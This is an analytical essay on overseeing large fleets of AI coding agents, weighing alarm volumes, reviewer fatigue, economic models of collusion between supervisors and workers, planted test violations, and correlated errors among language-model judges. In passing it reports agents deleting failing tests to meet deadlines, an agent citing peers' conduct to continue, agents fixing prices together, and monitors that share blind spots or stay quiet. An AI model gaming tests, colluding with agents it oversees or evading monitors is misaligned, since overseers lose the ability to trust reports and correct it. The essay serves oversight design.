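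People also disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) labeled 125 deliberately difficult coding actions and had a language model judge them in the roles of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. These reviewers were simulated, but engineers on 200 teams could easily differ as much. Headquarters would then receive many cases from its cautious teams and few from its relaxed ones, regardless of where the danger was.

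### The burden of alarms

A monitor that reads every action can catch cases that agents fail to escalate, but it will produce many false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose agents take one million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so somebody has to review about 112 alarms for each real one.

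A monitor that caught every harmful action would raise only one more real alarm. To make half of the alarms real, the company would have to cut false alarms from 1,000 to nine, which means wrongly flagging fewer than one harmless action in 100,000. For a large fleet, the false alarm rate often matters more than the share of harmful actions caught.

The invented fleet takes 14.4 million actions a day. At the same rates, its monitor would raise about 14,500 alarms, of which 130 are real. If each takes two minutes to check, that is full-time work for 60 people at headquarters. Each of the 200 engineers could instead check about 73 alarms from their own team, which would take almost two and a half hours a day. The engineers would probably work faster, because they know what their agents are doing. But each would see a real alarm only about twice every three days, so they may stop expecting one.

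### What repeated approval does to people

Figures from Anthropic suggest that people run out of time to read agents' output long before they have 50 agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for each hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded with what the company calls meta-work, such as monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of agent sessions in six months, according to Neely's *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* (2026), which takes the figure from another writer's account of Anthropic's report.

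*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Anthropic's agent sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Neely objects that this measure includes time when employees have gone home for the night. The figure therefore probably exaggerates how scarce human attention is during working hours. Anthropic is also unusual in that its staff build the agents they use.

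An overseer who has time to answer every request may still stop paying attention to what they approve when one request follows another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this problem, called approval fatigue. It is a position paper that draws on decades of research about automation and contains no new measurements. There is some support from industry, where companies have little reason to invent a weakness in their own products. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

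Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage goes beyond tiredness. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves operators with less practice and less awareness of what is happening, so they are less prepared to step in when they are most needed. An engineer who no longer writes code may gradually lose the ability to judge an agent's code. Training could make this worse if a company treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains its agents on them, because the agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

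One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how quickly overseers get worse or how much training would help. A company would also have trouble detecting the decline from ordinary records. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can overwhelm their overseers long before any visible failure, and until then the log will show that a person approved every action.

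Sending more cases to human reviewers can make a system less safe if the reviewers tire. Turan simulated this using the same 125 coding actions. A language model scored how risky each action was, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes for the first 25 cases, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further case. From the 65th case on, it caught only 20% of dangerous actions. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When only the riskiest 64% were sent, 42% got through. For a reviewer who could handle 50 cases before tiring, the best share to send was 72%.

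A simulation that assumes reviewers tire this quickly will almost inevitably produce an optimum like this one, and Turan is clear that nobody fitted the curve to real people. The simulation still helps show how a company might choose a monitor. Suppose the monitor that raises 1,009 alarms has a stricter setting, which catches seven of the 10 harmful actions and raises only 100 false alarms. If tired reviewers recognize 60% of the nine real alarms in the long list and fresh reviewers recognize 95% of the seven in the short list, the company would stop 5.4 harmful actions with the first setting and 6.7 with the stricter one, even though the stricter one catches fewer. To know whether this applies to its own reviewers, a company would have to measure how their accuracy changes over a day.

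### What people notice and remember

Overseers' attention can also go to the wrong failures. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of 23 kinds of failure, and the kinds they rated most serious were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Fifteen of 17 users had experienced an agent giving in to them against the evidence, which is visible in any conversation. Only five of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control, and one of 14 had known one to expose private information. Those failures may be rarer, or users may have missed them. Each user rated only five kinds, so each kind had 14 to 17 ratings, and the ratings are users' opinions, not tests of whether they notice failures.

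The same users were poor at recalling failures. When asked for an example of an agent failing them, before they had read any descriptions of failures, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific one. Nobody mentioned flattery or excessive apologies, though 81% of those who later read about these said they had experienced them. How often users recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how many had experienced it.

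This matters for any hierarchy in which overseers write reports from memory. If headquarters asks its 200 engineers what went wrong this month, they will report the failures they remember best. It would do better to ask about specific failures, one at a time, or to have the engineers judge a random sample of actions from the log.

### Paying people to watch for rare failures

It is hard to give people a reason to stay alert when an agent rarely fails. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that more reliable AI makes vigilance more expensive, because people have to put effort into checking work that is almost always right.

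Suppose carefully checking an item takes effort that an overseer values at $1, and catches 90% of errors. The company can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for every item that turns out to be correct. Checking affects the bonus only when the agent has made an error. If agents err on 10% of items, checking raises the overseer's chance of a bonus by nine percentage points, so the bonus must be at least about $11 to make the effort worthwhile. If agents err on 0.1% of items, the bonus must be at least about $1,111, and the company pays it on nearly every item because agents rarely err. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of getting people to make any effort grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear.

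A monitor reduces this problem. If 10 actions in a million are harmful, an overseer who had to check every action would need a bonus of about $111,000 per action. If the overseer checks only the monitor's alarms, of which one in 112 is real, the bonus falls to about $125 per alarm. That is still too much for a practical wage, but fewer false alarms would lower it further, as well as saving the overseer time.

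Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. The company could also base pay on these errors. If it plants one in 5% of items and pays $22 for each one caught, a careful overseer earns about $1 per item, which roughly covers the effort, and a careless one earns nothing. The cost no longer depends on how rarely the agents fail. This works only if overseers can't tell planted errors from real ones and the company penalizes false accusations, so that nobody profits from flagging everything.

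Wharton also notes that oversight takes less work when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the weak ones. This favors overseers close to the work, who are more likely to know, for example, that their agents handle page layouts well but make mistakes with time zones. But an overseer close to the work may also benefit from approving it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating responsibility for the work from oversight of it. A company that follows this advice loses some local knowledge but gains an overseer who has no deadline to meet.

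AI monitors need no wages and don't get bored, so a company might hope to avoid these problems by removing people from the lower layers. It would then depend on the monitors to report what they detect.

### Facts that never reach the decision

AI agents can fail to pass on facts even without fatigue or layers between them. Anthropic's August 2026 experiment measured this in groups of four agents, using a design from psychology called a hidden profile. The facts that all members share favor the wrong option, so a group can choose well only if members mention their private facts and the others give those facts enough weight.

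The success rate was about 85% for Mythos 5 and 17% to 36% for the other models. Each rate is based on 400 decisions, so sampling error is at most about five percentage points either way. The other models did worse than a coin flip, which would have been right half the time.

A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, so the groups' errors arose in discussion. Anthropic compares this to research on human groups, whose members often don't volunteer what only they know, or don't press the point once a consensus has formed. Groups of more capable models did better, but even the best fell about 15 percentage points short of a single agent with all the facts.

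The layer calculation assumed that every fact was equally likely to survive a summary, but this experiment suggests that a fact known to only one agent is especially likely to be lost. Exceptions are often facts of this kind. If nine teams report that a release is ready and the tenth mentions an odd gap in the login records, a summary that says "nearly all teams ready" keeps most of the information but leaves out the gap, which is the part that matters. Anthropic built every case so that the shared facts would mislead, so the 85% doesn't estimate how often agents make good decisions in general. Nobody seems to know how common such cases are in real fleets.

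The single agent's near-perfect score supports centralizing a decision when one overseer can review all the relevant facts, which is possible with four agents but not with 10,000. The invented company could centralize selected decisions, such as a release of the login library, by having the affected teams send headquarters their facts rather than a recommendation. Headquarters could also ask each team for anything the other teams are unlikely to know.

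An overseer told to give more weight to lone reports would catch more hidden facts but also believe more lies. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had an agent choose routes and make similar decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agent was not told that any source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Anthropic's Sonnet models became less accurate at choosing routes, falling to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

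## Can a delegated overseer be trusted to report misbehavior?

The overseer who knows most about a team's agents may also have the most to lose by reporting them. In the invented company, each engineer depends on 50 agents to meet a deadline, and an engineer who tells headquarters that those agents delete failing tests may lose a week of work. Economists study this problem in three-level firms with a boss, a supervisor and a worker. They ask what the supervisor and the worker could gain by deceiving the boss together, and how much the boss must pay to prevent it.

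### The price of an honest report

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) gives the example of a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The boss sees only that the parts arrive. A production engineer tests a sample from each batch and reports how many are faulty.

If nobody can make secret payments, the boss can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying. She then bases the worker's pay on the engineer's reports.

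Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer, and the boss cuts the worker's pay by $100 whenever the engineer reports faults. A worker with a faulty batch would pay up to $100 for a clean report, and the fixed wage gives the engineer no reason to refuse. They might settle on $50, which leaves both better off, and the boss hears that every batch is fine. In this extreme case the engineer is useless to the boss, who shouldn't hire one. The boss can do better by tying the engineer's pay to something related to quality that she observes later, such as customer returns.

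In Tirole's 1986 model, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. The boss first sets pay for the supervisor and the worker. The supervisor then either finds proof about the worker or finds nothing, and the two can secretly agree on what he reports. Because supervisors often find nothing, the boss can't tell whether one who reports nothing is hiding evidence.

To break the deal in the example, the boss has to pay the engineer at least $100 for each proof of faults, so that the worker can't profitably outbid her. If the engineer finds proof in one batch out of five, these bonuses average $20 a batch, and the boss can lower the fixed wage by $20 to compensate. The bonuses would then add nothing to her costs if the engineer cared only about average pay. But most people dislike pay that depends on luck, so the engineer will want a higher average in return, and preventing collusion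 costs the boss that extra amount. She could reduce it by cutting the worker's penalty to $40, because a $40 bonus would then be enough, but the worker would have less reason to avoid faults. Tirole concludes that collusion limits the incentives a hierarchy can use and pushes organizations toward impersonal rules.

The cost of preventing collusion depends on what the supervisor monitors. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that collusion costs the boss nothing extra when the supervisor monitors effort and reports verifiable evidence. A likely reason is that the boss never has to pay a bonus for proof of shirking if the threat of exposure stops the worker from shirking. The supervisor can find proof of a worker's ability however hard everyone works, so the boss pays that bonus regularly. A bonus for proof of misbehavior therefore costs little only if the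 threat of exposure deters misbehavior, which may not be true of AI agents.

Tirole expected most secret rewards to be non-monetary. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and told management little about their shops. An engineer who keeps quiet about agents' misbehavior gets a similar reward when the agents finish on time.

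### Why delegate anyway?

A boss who distrusts her supervisor could monitor the worker herself. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1995) shows that this can be worse than delegating, even if she monitors just as well as the supervisor does. In the model, the worker's effort is hidden, only whoever monitors sees the result, and nobody can commit in advance to monitoring.

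Suppose a boss promises a worker $100 whenever the boss sees good work. Once the work is done, checking it takes time and may cost the boss $100, so she would rather not check. The worker foresees this and works less hard. A supervisor doesn't pay the bonus, so he doesn't have the same reason to avoid checking, and the boss can design his pay so that he does check. Strausz calls this the incentive effect. Delegation also lets the boss make wage promises that nobody would believe if she did the monitoring, which Strausz calls the commitment effect. According to the version published in 1997, collusion weakens the commitment effect, but the incentive effect is enough to keep delegation profitable.

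A company can partly solve the commitment problem with software that monitors every action, whether or not headquarters wants to know the results. But somebody still has to judge what the software finds, and an office that badly wants to release a product is poorly suited to do that.

If the company hires supervisors, it must decide whether to deal with the workers directly or leave that to the supervisors. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) models a worker who privately knows how productive he is and a risk-averse supervisor who gets signals about it but can't prove them. The two can collude, but each knows things the other doesn't. The boss can communicate and contract with both of them (centralization), or contract only with the supervisor, who makes his own contract with the worker (delegation). Both arrangements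 give her the same result, probably because the supervisor and the worker can undo a central contract with a private one.

They also found that such a supervisor is worth having even though nobody can verify his reports. This result depends on the colluders hiding information from each other, which makes it harder for them to agree on a bribe. Two copies of the same AI model that share a record of their work may have less information to hide from each other.

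Delegating to a supervisor isn't always equivalent to contracting directly with both the supervisor and the worker. Celik (2009), in *Mechanism Design with Collusive Supervision*, studied a supervisor who knows part of what the worker knows. Under a standard condition on how workers differ, delegating to this supervisor leaves the boss worse off than having no supervisor, while contracting with both leaves her better off. Asseyer (2020) let the boss choose what the supervisor learns. She should delegate if the supervisor has a large budget or the work has little value, and contract with both directly if the budget is small and the work is valuable. Mookherjee (2006) judged in an earlier survey, *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, that collusion typically widens the range of cases in which delegation can do as well as any other arrangement.

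The disagreement matters less for a fleet than for a firm. In the models of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues and of Celik, direct communication with the worker never hurts the boss and sometimes helps her a lot. In a firm, this communication takes up a manager's time, but a company running AI agents can copy their logs to headquarters at almost no expense. It can therefore leave most judgments to the engineers without letting them control what headquarters can see.

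### Who monitors the monitor?

Headquarters could hire a second overseer to investigate the first, then a third to investigate the second. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, analyzed a chain like this in which investigations take effort and sometimes fail, every monitor cares only about money, and any monitor who catches the previous one can accept a bribe to keep quiet.

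Let P₁ be the penalty for the first monitor if the second exposes him. The second will refuse a bribe only if his reward R₂ satisfies

R₂ ≥ P₁ + αP₂,

where P₂ is his own penalty if the third monitor accuses him, and α is the chance that the third does so wrongly. But a large reward also tempts him to accuse the first monitor without investigating. To prevent that, P₂ has to be large, and the third monitor then needs an even larger reward to turn down a bribe. Rewards grow without limit along the chain, so with a finite budget nobody investigates honestly at any level. Strulovici takes this as evidence that institutions need some people who behave ethically without being paid for it. A company might hope to train AI monitors to be like that, but it would have to check that the training worked.

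Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) shows how to check a monitor without adding another one above it. In a 2010 version of the paper, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a fixed wage, he can skip the counting. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can give that report every night without counting. Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

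Governments already use staged situations to test inspectors and police officers. The US Transportation Security Administration shows airport inspectors false images of bombs on their screens, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they would hand them in.

For an AI monitor, points in training or evaluation can replace the wage. Suppose headquarters scores a monitor on 1,000 cases. Headquarters secretly arranged violations in 200 of them, such as an agent opening a dummy customer file, and has checked that the other 800 are clean. The monitor earns 5 points for correctly reporting a violation and 1.25 for correctly reporting that a case is clean, and the effort of reading a case counts as a loss of half a point.

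| What the monitor does | Points from clean cases | Points from violations | Cost of reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and reports honestly | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Reads everything but hides half the violations | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Reads nothing and calls every case clean | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reads nothing and calls every case a violation | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

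An overseer earns the most points by working honestly, and one that hides half of the violations earns no more than one that reads nothing. The points follow Rahman's rule that the reward for a correct report must rise as tests become rarer. If only one case in 100 were a planted violation, a correct report would have to earn 100 points instead of 5.

Headquarters can also use planted violations to measure what share of violations an overseer reports. An overseer that hides one violation in 10 has less than a 5% chance of reporting all of 29 planted ones. Testing each of the 200 teams this thoroughly every month would take 5,800 planted violations, which is tiny compared with the fleet's 432 million monthly actions.

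Rahman assumes the worker does as he is told, so the only violations are the ones the boss arranged. In a real fleet, a monitor that correctly reports a violation nobody planted would lose points unless headquarters investigated the report before scoring it. Rahman also assumes the boss can prove afterward what she arranged and can make large payments. The contract's main weakness is collusion. If the worker tells the monitor about his secret instructions, the monitor can give the right answer without looking. Headquarters therefore has to keep the test cases secret from both the team's agents and its engineer, which is a good reason to run the tests centrally even where teams do the rest of the oversight.

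A failed test doesn't show whether the overseer kept quiet or never looked. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from a deal to stop monitoring. It concludes that the boss can ignore deals to stop monitoring when supervision takes little effort and is likely to turn something up. Both conditions usually hold for a program that reads logs, but not for a tired engineer. The company can also record which cases each overseer opened.

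### What experiments and models with AI agents add

Headquarters may have to work out which of several AI overseers is lying in its reports. Anthropic tested a simple version of this problem with four sources, one of which lied. The sources reported on overlapping parts of the truth, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

Anthropic compared the agents with two fixed strategies. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored a source as soon as contradictions with two others showed that it was lying. Newer models generally came closer to the result an agent would have achieved if it had known from the start which source was lying.

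The liar in this experiment followed a script and lied at a fixed rate. An overseer that protects its team might lie only about one serious violation, which would be harder to catch. Comparing reports also requires overseers to see some of the same work. In the invented company, each engineer watches a different team, so no one else's report can contradict theirs. Headquarters would have to create the overlap, for example by having a second monitor read part of each team's log.

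Shen and colleagues found in 2026 that organizations of AI agents acted less ethically than a single agent. A company therefore can't assume agents that behave well alone will behave well in a group, or that naming one of them supervisor will fix the problem.

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study team size and incentives. In the model, a designer chooses how many agents to put on a team and how large a bonus to pay them for measured output. The measurement gets noisier as the team grows, and the agents dislike risk. When the noise follows a power of team size, the designer should respond to worse measurement by shrinking the team and keeping the bonus the same. For example, if the variance of the noise rises with the square of team size, the best bonus is always half the value of the output. If the variance then quadruples at every team size, the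 best team is half as large.

Ray then adds a supervisor, which may be an AI, and pays it according to the team's measured output. More monitoring doesn't raise the supervisor's average pay, but it makes that pay less random, so a supervisor that dislikes risk will do some monitoring. Everyone else's pay becomes less random too. The result about team size still holds, and Ray finds that the best supervisors should watch the best workers.

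For a fleet, the useful lesson is that each overseer should supervise fewer agents when their work is hard to measure. The model is much less informative about honesty, because Ray's supervisor can monitor too little but can't hide what it finds or collude with the workers. If it could, paying it for the team's measured output would be dangerous, because the supervisor and the workers would all gain from exaggerating that output. The model also assumes that AI agents want money and dislike risk. Ray argues that an agent with very low payoffs might exhaust its budget and shut down, but most language-model agents today have no budget of their own to protect.

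### Collusion without bribes

Agents have no wages, so a worker agent can't pay a monitor to keep quiet. They can still end up on the same side.

The simplest reason a monitor may fail to report misbehavior is that it shares training with the agent it oversees, which makes it unlikely to object to choices it would have made itself. This can happen without any collusion between them, and larger rewards for reporting wouldn't help because the monitor doesn't recognize the choices as misbehavior.

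Deference to peers can have a similar effect. Anthropic's voting groups often ignored facts that only one member knew, and in the OpenAI case an agent cited its peers' conduct as a reason to continue. A monitor that sees 49 agents doing the same thing may also conclude that the behavior is normal.

Joint reward comes closest to Tirole's problem. If the company trains or scores a monitor on whether its team finishes the job, a report that stops the work lowers the monitor's score. Agents seem able to respond to such incentives without much help. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market as competing sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. Those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any direct channel still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. These sellers stood to gain from high prices, so the result doesn't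 imply that monitors with no stake in the work would collude. But it suggests that banning private messages won't be enough to prevent collusion if the monitor has a stake.

### Keeping overseers independent

The easiest remedy for joint reward is to score monitors only on the accuracy of their reports. The other remedies all let someone outside the team see its work.

A monitor could send its reports to headquarters as well as to the team's engineer. In human organizations, reporting to headquarters can expose a person to retaliation. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) model a boss who relies on an informed monitor's messages to decide when to intervene, and point out that the person under suspicion can credibly threaten to retaliate against likely whistleblowers. An AI monitor has no career to lose, but an engineer who dislikes its reports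 could replace it or change its instructions. Headquarters should therefore control the monitor's settings. It can do so without reading every report, which avoids a return to the 14,500 alarms a day that made central review so expensive.

Headquarters can randomly audit the alarms that engineers dismiss. With 130 real alarms a day across 200 teams, each engineer sees about 20 a month. Rechecking 5% of dismissed alarms at two minutes each would take about three people. An engineer who dismissed every real alarm would have a 64% chance of having at least one rechecked within a month and a 95% chance within three months, but one who hid a single serious violation would have only a 5% chance. Because audits would probably miss rare concealment, the most serious kinds of alarm should go to headquarters automatically. Audits of alarms also can't find what the monitor never flagged, so the company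 also needs planted violations or random samples of the log.

Rotating overseers makes secret deals harder to sustain. Tirole argues that long relationships help people enforce such deals, and that this explains why firms hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants around. But overseers lose local knowledge when they move. If engineers changed teams every three months and needed two weeks to learn what the new agents were doing, they would be poorly informed for about 15% of the time. Rotating AI monitors loses less knowledge, since a new one can read the old one's notes, but if both are copies of the same model, they still share the effects of their training.

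The most direct way to address shared training is to build the monitor on a different model from the agents, though the two models may still make some of the same errors. The monitor will probably know less about the team than the engineer does, so it may flag a legitimate test deletion as cheating. The company can accept some of these mistakes if the monitor only reports the deletion, the engineer decides what to do about it, and headquarters gets a copy of the report and the decision.

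## How many checks should an action pass, and do they fail together?

A second check catches some of the bad actions that the first one misses, but it also blocks some good ones. Its value depends on how the company combines the two verdicts and how often both checks miss the same bad actions.

### Two approvals or one

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining judgments that are sometimes wrong. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, every screener must approve a project before it goes ahead. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. A market works like a polyarchy, because an inventor can take a rejected idea to another firm.

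Suppose two screeners each pass 95% of good actions and 10% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of good actions get through, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad ones. If one approval is enough, an action fails only when both screeners reject it. That happens to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of good actions and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of bad ones, so 99.75% of good actions and 19% of bad ones get through.

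| Rule | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 95% | 10% |
| Both of two must approve | 90.25% | 1% |
| Either of two can approve | 99.75% | 19% |
| Two of three must approve | 99.3% | 2.8% |

The last row is a committee, which Sah and Stiglitz added in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988). That paper also weighs the benefit of more evaluations against their cost. In the table, the committee does better than a single screener on both good and bad actions, but it takes at least twice as many checks.

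The two rules for a pair of screeners give different results only when one screener approves and the other rejects. A 1985 version of the first paper points out that the choice therefore depends on whether actions with mixed reviews are worth allowing on average. In the example, 9.5% of good actions and 18% of bad ones get mixed reviews. If one action in 1,000 is bad, about 530 good actions get mixed reviews for every bad one that does. The company should require both approvals if a bad action does more than 530 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a good one.

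Irreversible actions, such as payments, will often exceed that threshold, while changes to a team's own code usually won't. One approval is enough for such code changes. It also requires fewer checks, because the second screener reviews only what the first rejected. A good action gets 1.05 checks on average, compared with 1.95 when both must approve.

Under the one-approval rule, an agent in a large fleet could keep asking reviewers until one agrees. If 20 independent reviewers each pass 10% of bad actions, there is an 88% chance that at least one will approve a given bad action. The company would have to limit how many reviewers an agent can try.

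Screeners may also behave differently under different approval rules. Sah and Stiglitz found that screeners should be stricter when one approval is enough, because nobody will recheck what they approve and some of the projects they see have already been rejected by another screener. When both must approve, each can be more lenient. If each then passes 20% of bad actions instead of 10%, the two together pass 4% instead of 1%. A company should therefore measure its reviewers' error rates under the rule it plans to use.

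### A shared blind spot

The calculations so far also assume that the two screeners' errors are independent. Suppose instead that half of each screener's misses come from a blind spot they share.

Out of 1,000 bad actions, each screener still passes 100. Fifty of these are in the shared blind spot, so both screeners pass them. Each screener also passes 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3%. Those misses are independent, so the second screener passes about 5.3% of the 50 that the first one passed, or about 2.6. In total, both screeners pass about 52.6 of the 1,000 bad actions, or about 5.3%, compared with 1% for independent screeners.

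Adding screeners with the same blind spot hardly helps. Requiring a third approval reduces the share of bad actions allowed from 5.3% to 5.0%, and further approvals can't get it below 5%. If the screeners wrongly reject good actions independently, the third approval also reduces the share of good actions allowed from about 90% to 86%.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, and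 so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that different models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since models that all give the correct answer would then all be marked wrong. But such errors are unlikely to explain most of the agreement among weaker models, which make many real mistakes.

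A majority vote can't recover an answer that only a few models know. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions got a correct answer from at least one of 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Other researchers measured error correlation, which is 0 when two judges err independently and 1 when they always err together. The shared blind spot above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. If a panel has n judges and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, it carries about as much information as

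n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, although independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli chose sentences on which people often disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

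*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) is the test closest to current monitors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two responses was better in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. This estimate rests on about 30 errors per model, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three were right only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60.

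*SynthAVE*, a 2026 paper on labeling products for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though the panel still did better than any single judge.

These correlations can be applied to the two required approvals, assuming that each monitor still misses 10% of bad actions.

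| Pair of judges | Error correlation | Bad actions that get both approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% |
| Strong and weaker model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because none of these judges was looking for misbehavior by agents. Still, the results suggest that a half-shared blind spot is a realistic assumption.

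### Redundant programs

Long before language models, software engineers tried to make systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions, and using the majority's output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. The 27 programmers didn't communicate, but their programs often failed on the same inputs.

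*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The task was to write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and 48 versions passed the entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometric mistake, using the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the programming language or the coding product didn't remove the overlap.

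Redundancy still helped a great deal. A single version failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times. The worst version failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. A second check is therefore less useful when errors are shared, but it still helps.

Voting among several versions of a program helped less when one model wrote them all. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. With five versions from the same model, voting delivered 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for versions from different models. Varying the prompts had almost no effect, so giving copies of one monitor different instructions is probably a poor substitute for using different models.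 The failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is a problem for oversight because serious misbehavior is also likely to involve unusual situations.

### Agents that all do the same thing

Shared tendencies affect the agents' behavior as well as the checks on it. In one case, 18 of 30 agents named their copy of the code "mvp-game-loop", though nobody had suggested that name. Anthropic also asked agents to write short stories on any subject, and in several runs more than one agent called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it told a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have warned each other.

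A duplicate title does no harm, but the same tendency can lead agents to make the same bad decision thousands of times. In the invented company, if one agent decides that deleting a slow test is the easiest way to meet a deadline, agents on many of the 200 teams may decide the same thing that week. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models. The invented company's agents have different tasks, but they would still face many of the same situations, such as a failing test just before a release.

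### One monitor or many copies of it

If one monitor covers the whole fleet, its blind spots apply to every team. Suppose agents on 20 teams start the same new kind of misbehavior, and each monitor has a 10% chance of being blind to it. With one central monitor, there is a 10% chance that all 20 cases go undetected. With 20 independent monitors, about two would miss the misbehavior, but the other 18 would raise alarms, and headquarters could then warn the remaining teams. Both arrangements miss the same number of cases on average, but the central monitor misses either all of them or none.

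*Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) similarly concludes that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralized economic system. However, a central monitor lets headquarters fix a known blind spot everywhere with one update, though a bad update would also reach everyone.

Delegation protects against this risk only if the local monitors differ from one another. If each of the 200 teams runs its own copy of the same model, all 200 monitors share the same blind spots. Each copy may have more context about its team's work, which helps when a monitor would otherwise miss something for lack of context, but not when the model fails to recognize a kind of misbehavior at all. The engineers who review alarms can't catch those failures either, because they see only what the monitors flag.

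Teams that choose their own monitors would probably pick similar ones, because the best or cheapest model for one team is usually a good choice for the others. Variety may therefore require a central decision. Headquarters could assign monitors from three model families across the 200 teams and let the engineers decide everything else about how to use them.

### Monitors from different model families

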